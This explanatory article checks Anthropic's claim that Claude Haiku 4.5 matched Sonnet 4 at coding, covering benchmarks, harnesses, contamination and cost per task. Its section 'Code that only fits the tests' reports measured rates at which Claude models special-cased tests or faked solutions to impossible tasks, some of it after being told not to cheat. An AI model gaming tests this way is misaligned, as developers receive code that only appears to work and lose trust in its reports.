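# Claude Haiku 4.5 and the falling price of near-frontier coding

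## What Anthropic released and what it claimed

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. The AI company Anthropic released it on 15 October 2025 as a small model, one that costs less and answers faster than Anthropic's larger models. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic compared it with Claude Sonnet 4, a bigger model that had been "state-of-the-art" five months earlier. Anthropic said the new model gave "similar levels of coding performance" at "one-third the cost and more than twice the speed".

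Anthropic's launch post used the word "similar", but the company made stronger claims elsewhere. Its product page, *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, described the model as "matching Sonnet 4's performance on coding, computer use, and agent tasks". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic is giving away its powerful Claude Haiku 4.5 AI for free*, a spokesperson called the model "largely as smart as Sonnet 4", without limiting the comparison to coding. The launch post's claim is the narrowest of the three and the easiest to test.

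### The models and their prices

In 2025 Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest. When it launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, it presented Opus as the most capable line and Sonnet as the balance between intelligence and efficiency, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Live blog* (2025). The number after the name marks the generation. The previous Haiku model, Haiku 3.5, dated from October 2024, so the small line had gone a year without a new model before Haiku 4.5.

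Developers who build on Claude pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. Per million tokens, Haiku 4.5 had a list price of $1 for input (what the model reads) and $5 for output (what it writes), while Sonnet 4 cost $3 and $15. For a job with a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, Haiku 4.5 would cost $1.00 plus $0.10, or $1.10, and Sonnet 4 would cost $3.00 plus $0.30, or $3.30. Anthropic's claim of one-third the cost exactly matches the ratio of the list prices, and it holds for any mix of input and output if both models use the same number of each. The models may use different numbers of tokens, so list prices alone don't determine how much less a finished task costs.

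Anthropic also offered up to 90% off the list price through prompt caching, which stores input that a developer sends repeatedly, and 50% off for work submitted in batches.

Anthropic's small models had become more expensive. Willison pointed out in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025) that Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80/$4 and the original Claude 3 Haiku only $0.25/$1.25. But the price of a given level of performance had fallen. If Anthropic's claim was right, the new model saved money for people who had been paying for Sonnet 4 to write code, though not for those who had been buying the cheapest Claude for simple jobs.

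### How SWE-bench Verified works

Anthropic's headline coding result was a score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original version, described in *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular projects on GitHub. They kept the changes that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. The average report was 195 words long, the average codebase had 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changed about 33 of them, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved under 2% of the tasks.

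Some of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test accepted only solutions that printed an exact warning the report never mentioned. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI removed every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem, which eliminated more than two thirds of them. The final 500 tend to be short: the developers judged that 196 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

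One task that the developers approved comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on (2*x)/(x-1) because the program used a variable, kern, before giving it a value. The report includes three lines of code that reproduce the crash. The model gets the report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix.

A language model cannot open files or run code by itself. It needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, returns the results and controls when an attempt ends. Anthropic described its own harness in a post about an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has two tools, one that runs commands in a terminal and one that views and edits files. To make an edit, the model supplies a passage of the existing code and a replacement. The tool swaps them only if the passage occurs exactly once; otherwise the model gets an error message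 and tries again. The loop runs until the model indicates that it has finished or fills its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

On the SymPy task, a model in this harness would probably start by listing the project's files. It would then write and run a short script that calls kernS on the reported expression to reproduce the crash. Next, it would open the source file, change the code so that kern always has a value, rerun the script and submit. Anthropic's post describes a similar 12-step sequence on a different task, though many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

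Grading starts only then, with tests that the model has not seen. SymPy's developers wrote one of these tests alongside the real fix, and it checks that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1) for the reported expression. The others are existing tests that passed before the change and must still pass. If every test passes, the task counts as solved, even if the code is ugly. A model that fixes the crash but breaks something else in SymPy gets no credit for the task.

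A score on this test depends on both the model and the harness. On a smaller version of the benchmark, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore also run models through the same minimal harness, which provides only a terminal, so that differences in the results come from the models.

### The published figures

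Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (22 May 2025) gives Sonnet 4's score and price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the third model in the table, came out on 29 September 2025, the day Fortune published *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*. The model's figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | List price | Extended thinking during the test |
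|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 73.3% | $1/$5 | Yes, up to 128,000 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 72.7% | $3/$15 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 77.2% | $3/$15 | Yes, up to 200,000 tokens |

Haiku 4.5 led Sonnet 4 by three tasks out of 500 and trailed Sonnet 4.5 by about 20. Anthropic averaged Haiku 4.5's score over 50 runs, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 model* (2025), and Sonnet 4.5's over 10. Anthropic gave no number of runs for Sonnet 4. It described Haiku 4.5's performance as "similar" to Sonnet 4's, and a lead of three tasks is too small to support a stronger claim.

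As the last column shows, Haiku 4.5 had extended thinking on and Sonnet 4 had it off. In this mode, the model writes out reasoning before it answers, which uses more tokens. Anthropic wrote that it was reporting the higher of Sonnet 4's results with and without thinking, so thinking would presumably not have helped Sonnet 4 here, and the comparison of scores is not exactly unfair. But Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, reached its near-tie with Sonnet 4 while reasoning at length, and the customer pays for that reasoning.

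All three figures also come from single attempts. In a separate test that used more computing power, Anthropic had Sonnet 4 make several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke visible tests and used another model to pick the best of the rest. Sonnet 4 then reached 80.2%. Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4's single-attempt score from May but was still well below this higher score from the same month.

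Anthropic claimed that Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Sonnet 4 in one area, computer use. The Decoder reported scores of 50.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 42.2% for Sonnet 4 on OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer by clicking and typing.

### What "frontier" meant

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. Sonnet 4 had a good claim to the label in May 2025, at least for coding. It scored 72.7%, compared with 72.5% for Opus 4, which cost five times as much, though Anthropic conceded that Sonnet 4 did not match Opus 4 "in most domains". By October, Anthropic was reserving the phrase "our frontier model" for Sonnet 4.5, which it had released two weeks earlier.

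Anthropic advertised "near-frontier performance" in its launch post for Haiku 4.5, but its *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, says "It is not a frontier model". These descriptions can both be true, because "near" meant about five months behind, going by Anthropic's own coding scores. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* places the model 16th on a broader index of capability, out of the 144 models the research group was tracking at the release. That ranking fits the system card better than it fits some of the marketing, such as a customer's description of Haiku 4.5 as "a fast frontier model", which Anthropic quoted in the launch post.

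Because Haiku 4.5 did not appear to advance the frontier, Anthropic gave it a lighter alignment assessment that relied mostly on automated methods. The company also released it under a less restrictive safety level than Sonnet 4.5, because in tests for dangerous capabilities it stayed well below the thresholds that would have required the stricter level.

### How Anthropic made it

Anthropic has disclosed the kinds of data used to train Haiku 4.5, but almost none of the quantities. The data included public internet text up to February 2025, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. People and other AI systems supplied the ratings.

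Anthropic gave more detail about how it trained Haiku 4.5 to manage its context window, which held 200,000 tokens at release and can fill up during long tasks. In training, the model received exact information about how much of the window it had used, and it learned to wrap up when the limit was close and to keep working when it was not. Anthropic found that this, along with other measures, reduced what it called "laziness", where a model stops early or cuts corners. This matters particularly for coding, because a model that stops halfway through a SWE-bench task fails it.

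In the system card, Anthropic also briefly mentions that some of the earlier training used reasoning text written by previous models. There is little evidence that this explains the whole release, although training a small model on a larger one's output is a well-known way to pass on ability cheaply. Anthropic did not name the earlier models or give the amount of text, and it made the same remark about Sonnet 4.5, so the practice was not unique to the small model.

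Anthropic did not publish Haiku 4.5's parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size. It described Haiku 4.5 as the smallest model in the Claude range, smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Because it also keeps the model's weights private, outsiders cannot count the parameters and don't know how much of the lower price reflects a smaller model and how much reflects better engineering or a thinner profit margin.

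### What Anthropic meant it for

Anthropic offered Haiku 4.5 to developers as a direct replacement for both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, implying that they could switch without losing quality. It also made the model available to free users of Claude.ai, its chat service. For paying customers, it emphasized uses where people notice delays, such as chat assistants, customer service, and pair programming.

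In a more novel use that Anthropic described, Sonnet 4.5 breaks a complex problem into a plan and then directs several copies of Haiku 4.5, which carry out the subtasks in parallel. On a large rewrite of a program, the planner would decide what has to change and each worker would take some of the files. The appeal is partly speed and partly a lower price. If the planner accounts for a tenth of all the tokens, the average input price is 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1, or $1.20 per million, against $3 if Sonnet 4.5 did everything. The output price falls in the same proportion. The real saving could be smaller, since each worker has to read its own share of the code and the planner has to check the results.

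Anthropic built a version of this into Claude Code, its programming tool. In a note that Willison reproduced, Catherine Wu, the tool's product manager, explained that Sonnet 4.5 remained the default, while Haiku 4.5 ran a helper that searches a codebase and gathers what the main model needs. A user who chose Haiku 4.5 as the default would get Sonnet 4.5 for planning and Haiku 4.5 for carrying out the plan. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* still suggests this division of labour for a much cheaper successor, with one of the company's larger models planning the work and handing the subtasks to Haiku.

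## Whether it matched Sonnet 4 at coding

Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. The 0.6-point lead is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If the 500 tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of one run for a model that can solve 73% of the pool is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 500), or about 2 points. A different draw of 500 tasks could easily have moved that model's score by 2 points and occasionally by 4.

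Anthropic averaged Haiku 4.5's score over 50 runs, which removes most of the variation between runs, but all 50 runs used the same 500 tasks. Sonnet 4 was tested on those tasks too, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The error on the gap between them is therefore probably smaller than it would be for two unrelated scores, but it would have to be much smaller for a gap of three tasks to be meaningful.

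Anthropic also tested the two models under different conditions. It used extended thinking only for Haiku 4.5, and it added an instruction to that model's prompt to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. In its notes on Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentions a prompt addition for a different benchmark but not for SWE-bench. The harness was otherwise much the same.

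These differences probably favour Haiku 4.5, though it is hard to tell by how much. Simply turning thinking on would presumably not have raised Sonnet 4's score, but in the May tests where Anthropic did use thinking, the limit was 64,000 tokens, half of Haiku 4.5's 128,000. Anthropic gave no score for Sonnet 4 with the higher limit and the extra instruction.

The test conditions matter most to developers who follow Anthropic's suggestion and replace Sonnet 4 with Haiku 4.5. Extended thinking is off by default in Haiku 4.5, and the 73.3% score doesn't measure how well the model codes without it.

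### Tests by outsiders

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran Haiku 4.5 on the same 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a terminal. It used each provider's default settings but raised the token limit to the maximum. With thinking on, Haiku 4.5 solved 66.6% of the tasks, compared with 69.0% for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, and 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 nearly matched Sonnet 4.5 on tasks that take a programmer under 15 minutes (82% vs. 83%) but fell behind on those that take 15 minutes to an hour (62% vs. 67%).

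Vals AI lists no score for Sonnet 4 in this harness. The closest substitute comes from the SWE-bench team, who wrote mini-SWE-agent and reported in July 2025 that it scored 65% with Sonnet 4. A direct comparison would put Haiku 4.5, at 66.6%, slightly ahead.

But the two set-ups seem to differ. The SWE-bench team (2025) apparently ran Sonnet 4 without extended thinking, and stopped any attempt that reached 250 steps or $3. In those runs GPT-5 was on par with Sonnet 4, roughly four points below its own Vals AI score. If Sonnet 4 had gained as much from Vals AI's set-up, it would have reached about 69% and beaten Haiku 4.5 by about two points. Neither gap is clearly larger than the sampling error.

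Vals AI had tested Sonnet 4 once before, in June 2025, using SWE-agent, an older harness with separate tools for searching and editing files. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* reports a score of 65.0% with thinking off. All three Claude models therefore scored about seven points lower outside Anthropic's harness: Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.3% to 66.6%, Sonnet 4.5 from 77.2% to 70.0%, and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 65.0%. According to Vals AI, Anthropic has claimed that its own harness adds ten points. Anthropic's scores are thus a poor guide to what a developer would get in another harness, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 stay close together because the drop is nearly the same for each model.

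Scores can depend heavily on the harness, as Princeton University's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini* shows on a random 50 of the 500 tasks. With thinking set to high, Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of them in SWE-agent but 40% in a second harness, presumably the HAL Generalist Agent, which is not specific to coding. The leaderboard lists Haiku 4.5 only with the Generalist Agent, where it solved 44% with thinking set to high, according to *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)*, and 24% without that setting, according to *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)*. The gap between Haiku 4.5's 44% and Sonnet 4.5's 72% therefore mostly reflects the different harnesses.

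The gap between 44% and 24% is ten tasks, more than chance would usually produce even in a sample this small. Haiku 4.5 may therefore depend heavily on thinking, although "high" meant only 4,096 tokens in these tests, about a thirtieth of the budget Anthropic allowed. The evidence is thin, since the 44% comes from one run and the 24% from two. The SWE-bench team (2025) warned about their own 50-task sample, which was slightly easier than the full set.

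In its launch post, Anthropic also quoted customers who had run their own tests. GitHub found the quality of Haiku 4.5's code comparable to Sonnet 4's, and Augment, which makes a coding assistant, put it at 90% of Sonnet 4.5's performance. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and the quotations include no details of the tests, so they add little evidence.

### Flaws in the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, selected because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests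 or descriptions.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the report never mentioned. The tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality the report didn't describe. For example, a SymPy developer fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

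The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If no model could solve any of the 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%.

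By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's tests. It failed only 15 tasks, so it solved at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of this may be skill, since a good programmer might solve a flawed task by guessing the function name that a project's developers would choose. A model might also find the answer in the test environment, which is why Epoch AI deletes each project's later history before a run.

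Some of it is probably memory, because the tasks and their solutions are public and are therefore hard to keep out of a model's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI first noticed it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the report did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

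OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about every task, for 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so for each strong case OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models questioned could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the report, for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one fix had changed and recited a code comment word for word.

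For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, this is little more than a reason for suspicion, because OpenAI tested neither model. A model could also score 73%, or about 366 tasks, without solving any near-impossible ones, since 418 tasks had no known flaw after the audit. If both models had seen the same solutions, both scores would be too high, but the gap between them could still be about right. The comparison would be misleading if one model remembered more than the other, and either could have. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, which would favour Sonnet 4, but Haiku 4.5 came out later and might have had more exposure to the benchmark.

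### A newer test of both models

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs, the company's research site, the 731 public tasks come from open-source projects with strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software based on the code to release it on the same terms. Scale AI hopes these licences deter AI companies from training on the code. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found some leaks, but they were much rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

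Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists both Claude models in the same harness, SWE-agent, with up to 250 turns per task and no limit on spending:

| Model | Share of 730 tasks solved | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.72% | ±3.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.70% | ±3.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.45% | ±3.5 points |

Haiku 4.5 solved about 24 fewer tasks than Sonnet 4. If the two models were equally good and their scores independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in five. Scale AI describes these as initial runs that may change, and its leaderboard does not list the thinking settings.

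Even so, this is the most useful single comparison of the two models, because one organisation ran both in the same harness, on tasks the models are less likely to have memorized. The result suggests Haiku 4.5 was close to Sonnet 4 at coding and, if anything, slightly worse. Its small lead in Anthropic's figures may be partly due to the generous thinking budget and the extra instruction, or to contamination, but the change in ranking could also be due to chance.

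### Code that only fits the tests

A model can pass a test without solving the problem. For example, if a developer gives it three sample lists and asks for a sorting function, it could write code that recognizes those three lists and returns the expected answers. Anthropic measured how often its models did this on coding problems it chose because earlier models, including Sonnet 4, often cheated on them. Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5, 16% for Opus 4 and 60% for Haiku 3.5.

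Anthropic's breakdown has no figure for Sonnet 4, but the company describes Haiku 4.5 as a clear improvement on the Claude 4 models on average across all its tests of this kind. Another of these tests gave the models tasks that were impossible by design. Haiku 4.5 faked a solution in 30% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 53%. When Anthropic explicitly told the models not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks, the rate was 23% for Haiku 4.5 and 20% for Sonnet 4.5.

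Writing code to fit the visible tests would not raise a model's score on SWE-bench, because the model never sees the tests that decide the result. But developers who write their own tests and let the model work until those tests pass risk getting code that works only on their examples. That risk is probably lower with Haiku 4.5 than it was with Sonnet 4, and it is lower still with Sonnet 4.5.

### Other skills

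Outside ordinary coding, Haiku 4.5 matched or beat Sonnet 4 at some tasks and was well behind at others. The OSWorld scores come from the launch post's table, and the other figures here come from Anthropic's system card.

| Test | Skill | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | Longer coding tasks | 16.45 of 45 (36.6%) | 15.4 of 42 (36.7%) |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 50.7% | 42.2% |
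| Cybench subset | Security challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| VCT | Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Planning laboratory work | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Planning laboratory work | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The coding subset is good evidence for Anthropic's claim because it shows that Haiku 4.5's overall score did not come from easy tasks alone. The fractions are there because Anthropic averaged over several attempts. The number of tasks differed by three between the two models, which would not change the comparison much.

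Anthropic counted each of the security challenges as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, regardless of how reliably it did so. Haiku 4.5 solved seven fewer challenges than Sonnet 4, which suggests that it could not solve, or could only rarely solve, some problems that Sonnet 4 could.

In biology, Anthropic judged Haiku 4.5 clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of five evaluations, but Haiku 4.5 did better on the first virology task. It also did better at reading figures (0.49 to 0.40), in a set of laboratory questions where it was otherwise behind. One possible explanation for the overall pattern is that training can teach a small model a procedure, such as reproducing a bug and then fixing it, more easily than a large store of specialist knowledge. The first virology task doesn't fit this explanation very well.

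Anthropic was roughly right when it wrote on its product page that Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 on coding and computer use. The spokesperson overstated the model's ability by calling it "largely as smart as Sonnet 4".

### How the similarity affected the safeguards

Anthropic relied on the same resemblance when it decided which safeguards Haiku 4.5 needed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company releases each model at an AI Safety Level (ASL). Models more capable of serious harm are released at higher levels, with stricter security and protection against misuse. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 under the stricter ASL-3. For a small model, it needed to show only that ASL-3 was unnecessary.

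In biology, the concern at ASL-3 is that a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Haiku 4.5 scored the same as or lower than Sonnet 4 on most of the biology tests, and Anthropic had already judged ASL-2 sufficient for Sonnet 4. For autonomy, Anthropic used the hard coding subset to check whether the model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Haiku 4.5 scored 36.6%, below the threshold of 50%.

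Anthropic based the decision on automated tests alone. It ran no trials of how much the model helped real people and brought in no experts to probe it for dangerous knowledge. It also skipped the pre-release testing by government partners that earlier models had undergone, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. It evaluated several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" ones that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the results for the most capable version.

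This reasoning works if models with similar scores are similarly dangerous. On the first virology task, though, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, which was closer to the 0.85 of Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4's 0.60. Anthropic traced the result mainly to the part of the task on designing genetic sequences. It gave the result little weight because Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.19 on sequence design in the second virology task, where Sonnet 4 scored 0.69.

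## What a finished task costs and how long it takes

Anthropic's figure of one-third compares what Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 cost per token. But a developer pays for a whole attempt at a task:

cost per task = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cache price) + (output × output price)

Cached input is the input covered by prompt caching, and fresh input is the rest. With the full 90% discount for caching, Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.10 for cached input and $5 for output, while Sonnet 4 costs $3, $0.30 and $15. Haiku 4.5 therefore costs a third as much as Sonnet 4 if both use the same number of tokens of each kind. It costs half as much if it uses 1.5 times as many of each, and the same if it uses three times as many.

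Extended thinking can push Haiku 4.5 well past that point. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the ability, price and speed of models, combines several tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. Dataconomy republishes the company's data. Its *Claude 4.5 Haiku (Reasoning)* (2026) lists 87 million output tokens for Haiku 4.5 with thinking on, and *Claude 4 Sonnet (Non-reasoning)* (2026) lists 6 million for Sonnet 4 with thinking off. If both models took the same version of the tests, the output alone cost $435 for Haiku 4.5 and $90 for Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher (37 vs. 33).

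### How caching changes the bill

Most of the tokens a coding agent uses are input, because the model has no memory between steps. As the SWE-bench team explains, mini-SWE-agent adds each step to the end of the conversation and resends the whole conversation to the model.

Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, 300 of which the model writes. The conversation ends up only 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on, or 820,000 in total. With perfect caching, only the newest 1,000 tokens at each step are fresh. Ignoring a small surcharge for storing text, the attempt would cost:

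| | Tokens | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 40,000 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| Cached input | 780,000 | $0.08 | $0.23 |
| Output | 12,000 | $0.06 | $0.18 |
| Total with caching | 832,000 | $0.18 | $0.53 |
| Total without caching | 832,000 | $0.88 | $2.64 |

Caching cuts the cost by a factor of five here, which is more than the difference between the two models. SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that regularly collects new problems from GitHub, reported a similar drop in practice. Sonnet 4's average cost per problem fell from $5.29 in the August 2025 release to $0.91 in September, after the benchmark's team discovered that Anthropic's models, unlike other frontier models, do not use caching unless the developer turns it on. The problems also changed between the two releases, so caching may not account for the whole drop.

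If Haiku 4.5 had used as many tokens as Sonnet 4 did in August, also without caching, it would have cost $1.76 per problem, a third of $5.29. That is nearly twice what Sonnet 4 cost in September. A developer running Sonnet 4 without caching in October 2025 could probably have saved more by turning caching on than by switching to Haiku 4.5.

Caching can also make up for a much higher list price. OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, cost about $0.26 and $1.02. But on SWE-rebench they cost nearly the same per problem, $0.51 and $0.44, apparently because only GPT-5 Codex used caching, which cost $0.125 per million cached tokens.

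### Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4.5

Vals AI published each model's cost, token use and time in its mini-SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The fourth column shows the cost per solved task, which is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | $0.37 | $0.56 | 2.01 million | 4m02s |
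| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | $0.81 | $1.16 | 1.36 million | 6m01s |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 | $0.39 | 0.58 million | 3m53s |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.8% | $0.05 | $0.08 | 0.53 million | 3m07s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | $0.35 | $0.64 | 0.69 million | 3m28s |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | $1.42 | $2.46 | 1.10 million | 9m48s |

Sonnet 4.5 has the same list price as Sonnet 4, three times Haiku 4.5's. Haiku 4.5 used 1.48 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5, so it should have cost 49% as much. It cost 46% as much, probably because the mix of fresh, cached and output tokens was slightly different. Most of Haiku 4.5's tokens must have been cached, because $0.37 for 2.01 million tokens is only $0.18 per million. Even if all the uncached tokens had been fresh input at $1 per million, about 90% of the total would have to be cached to bring the average that low.

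Haiku 4.5 also cost about half as much as Sonnet 4.5 per solved task. This measure includes the price of failed attempts but not the time a developer spends discovering the failures, so it slightly favors the model that fails more often. With tests that catch failures automatically, a developer could run Haiku 4.5 first and give Sonnet 4.5 only the third of tasks that Haiku 4.5 fails. That would cost about $0.37 + 0.334 × $0.81, or $0.64 per task, if those tasks cost Sonnet 4.5 no more than average. They are probably harder, so the real saving would be smaller.

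### Haiku 4.5 against Sonnet 4

Anthropic's claim compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which seems to have cost less per task than Sonnet 4.5. A developer of mini-SWE-agent, posting as klieret.bsky.social (2025), reported that Sonnet 4.5 took more steps and cost more to run than Sonnet 4, although both had the same list price. If so, using Haiku 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4 saved less per task than using it instead of Sonnet 4.5.

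Vals AI has no Sonnet 4 run in this harness, but the SWE-bench team's posts from August 2025 allow a rough estimate. GPT-5 mini cost $18 for all 500 tasks, or 3.6 cents each. The team said this was less than a fifth of GPT-5's cost, so GPT-5 cost more than 18 cents per task. When the team had an agent switch randomly between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, each task cost around 30 cents, roughly midway between the costs of the two models alone. Sonnet 4 must therefore have cost between 30 and 42 cents per task.

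Haiku 4.5's cost of 37 cents per task falls inside that range, so it may have saved nothing. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differed. The SWE-bench team's limits on steps and spending affect the average because agents, in the team's words, "succeed fast, but fail slowly", and failed attempts use up much of the money. Still, Anthropic's one-third figure would hold on this test only if Sonnet 4 cost $1.11 per task in Vals AI's set-up, which is more than Sonnet 4.5 cost.

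Princeton University ran all three Claude models in the same harness, CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research by running its code. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* lists a total cost of $43.93, *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* lists $50.27 and *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists $97.15. Haiku 4.5 thus cost 45% as much as Sonnet 4.5, almost the same ratio as in Vals AI's runs, and 87% as much as Sonnet 4. But it solved only 11% of the tasks, compared with Sonnet 4's 29%, so it cost more than twice as much as Sonnet 4 per solved task. Reproducing research is different work from fixing bugs, and Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking turned off.

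Other figures are more favorable to Haiku 4.5. In an earlier test on SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured $1.24 per task for Sonnet 4, and Haiku 4.5's $0.37 is 30% of that. But the earlier test used the older SWE-agent harness, which may explain most of the gap. SWE-rebench's costs for the two Sonnet models were close, at $0.91 for Sonnet 4 in September 2025 and $0.98 for Sonnet 4.5 in October, though on different problems. If Sonnet 4 was only 7% cheaper than Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 would have cost about half as much as Sonnet 4.

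A developer who switched from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 for this sort of work probably cut costs by between zero and half. A saving of two thirds is more plausible for short jobs with thinking off, where the two models' token use can't differ as much.

Turning thinking off doesn't always save money on longer jobs. On Princeton's 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists a cost of $65.31 for Haiku 4.5 with thinking set to high and an average of $147.89 without that setting. Sonnet 4.5, in what appears to be the same harness, cost $95.97 and $128.19 respectively. Without the setting, Haiku 4.5 therefore cost more than Sonnet 4.5, even though its list price is a third as high. One possible explanation is that a model that plans less takes more wrong turns, and each extra step means reading the whole conversation again. The leaderboard calculates costs as if there were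 no caching, which makes long attempts look especially expensive, and Haiku 4.5's two runs without the setting varied widely, costing about $87 and $209.

The same thing happened with a later Anthropic model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5, at its normal price, would cost more per task than the larger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and about three times as many turns.

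### Cheaper ways to get the same score

On Vals AI's test, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two months before Haiku 4.5, solved slightly more tasks than Haiku 4.5, cost 27% less and took about the same time. Its list price was higher, at $1.25/$10, but it used well under a third as many tokens.

GPT-5 mini solved 60.8% of the tasks, about six percentage points fewer than Haiku 4.5, at roughly a seventh of the cost. The SWE-bench team had found a similar result in August 2025, when GPT-5 mini solved 299 of the 500 tasks for $18, or 6 cents per solved task. GPT-5 mini looks like the better purchase for a developer with many small bugs and good tests, unless the extra six points matter a great deal.

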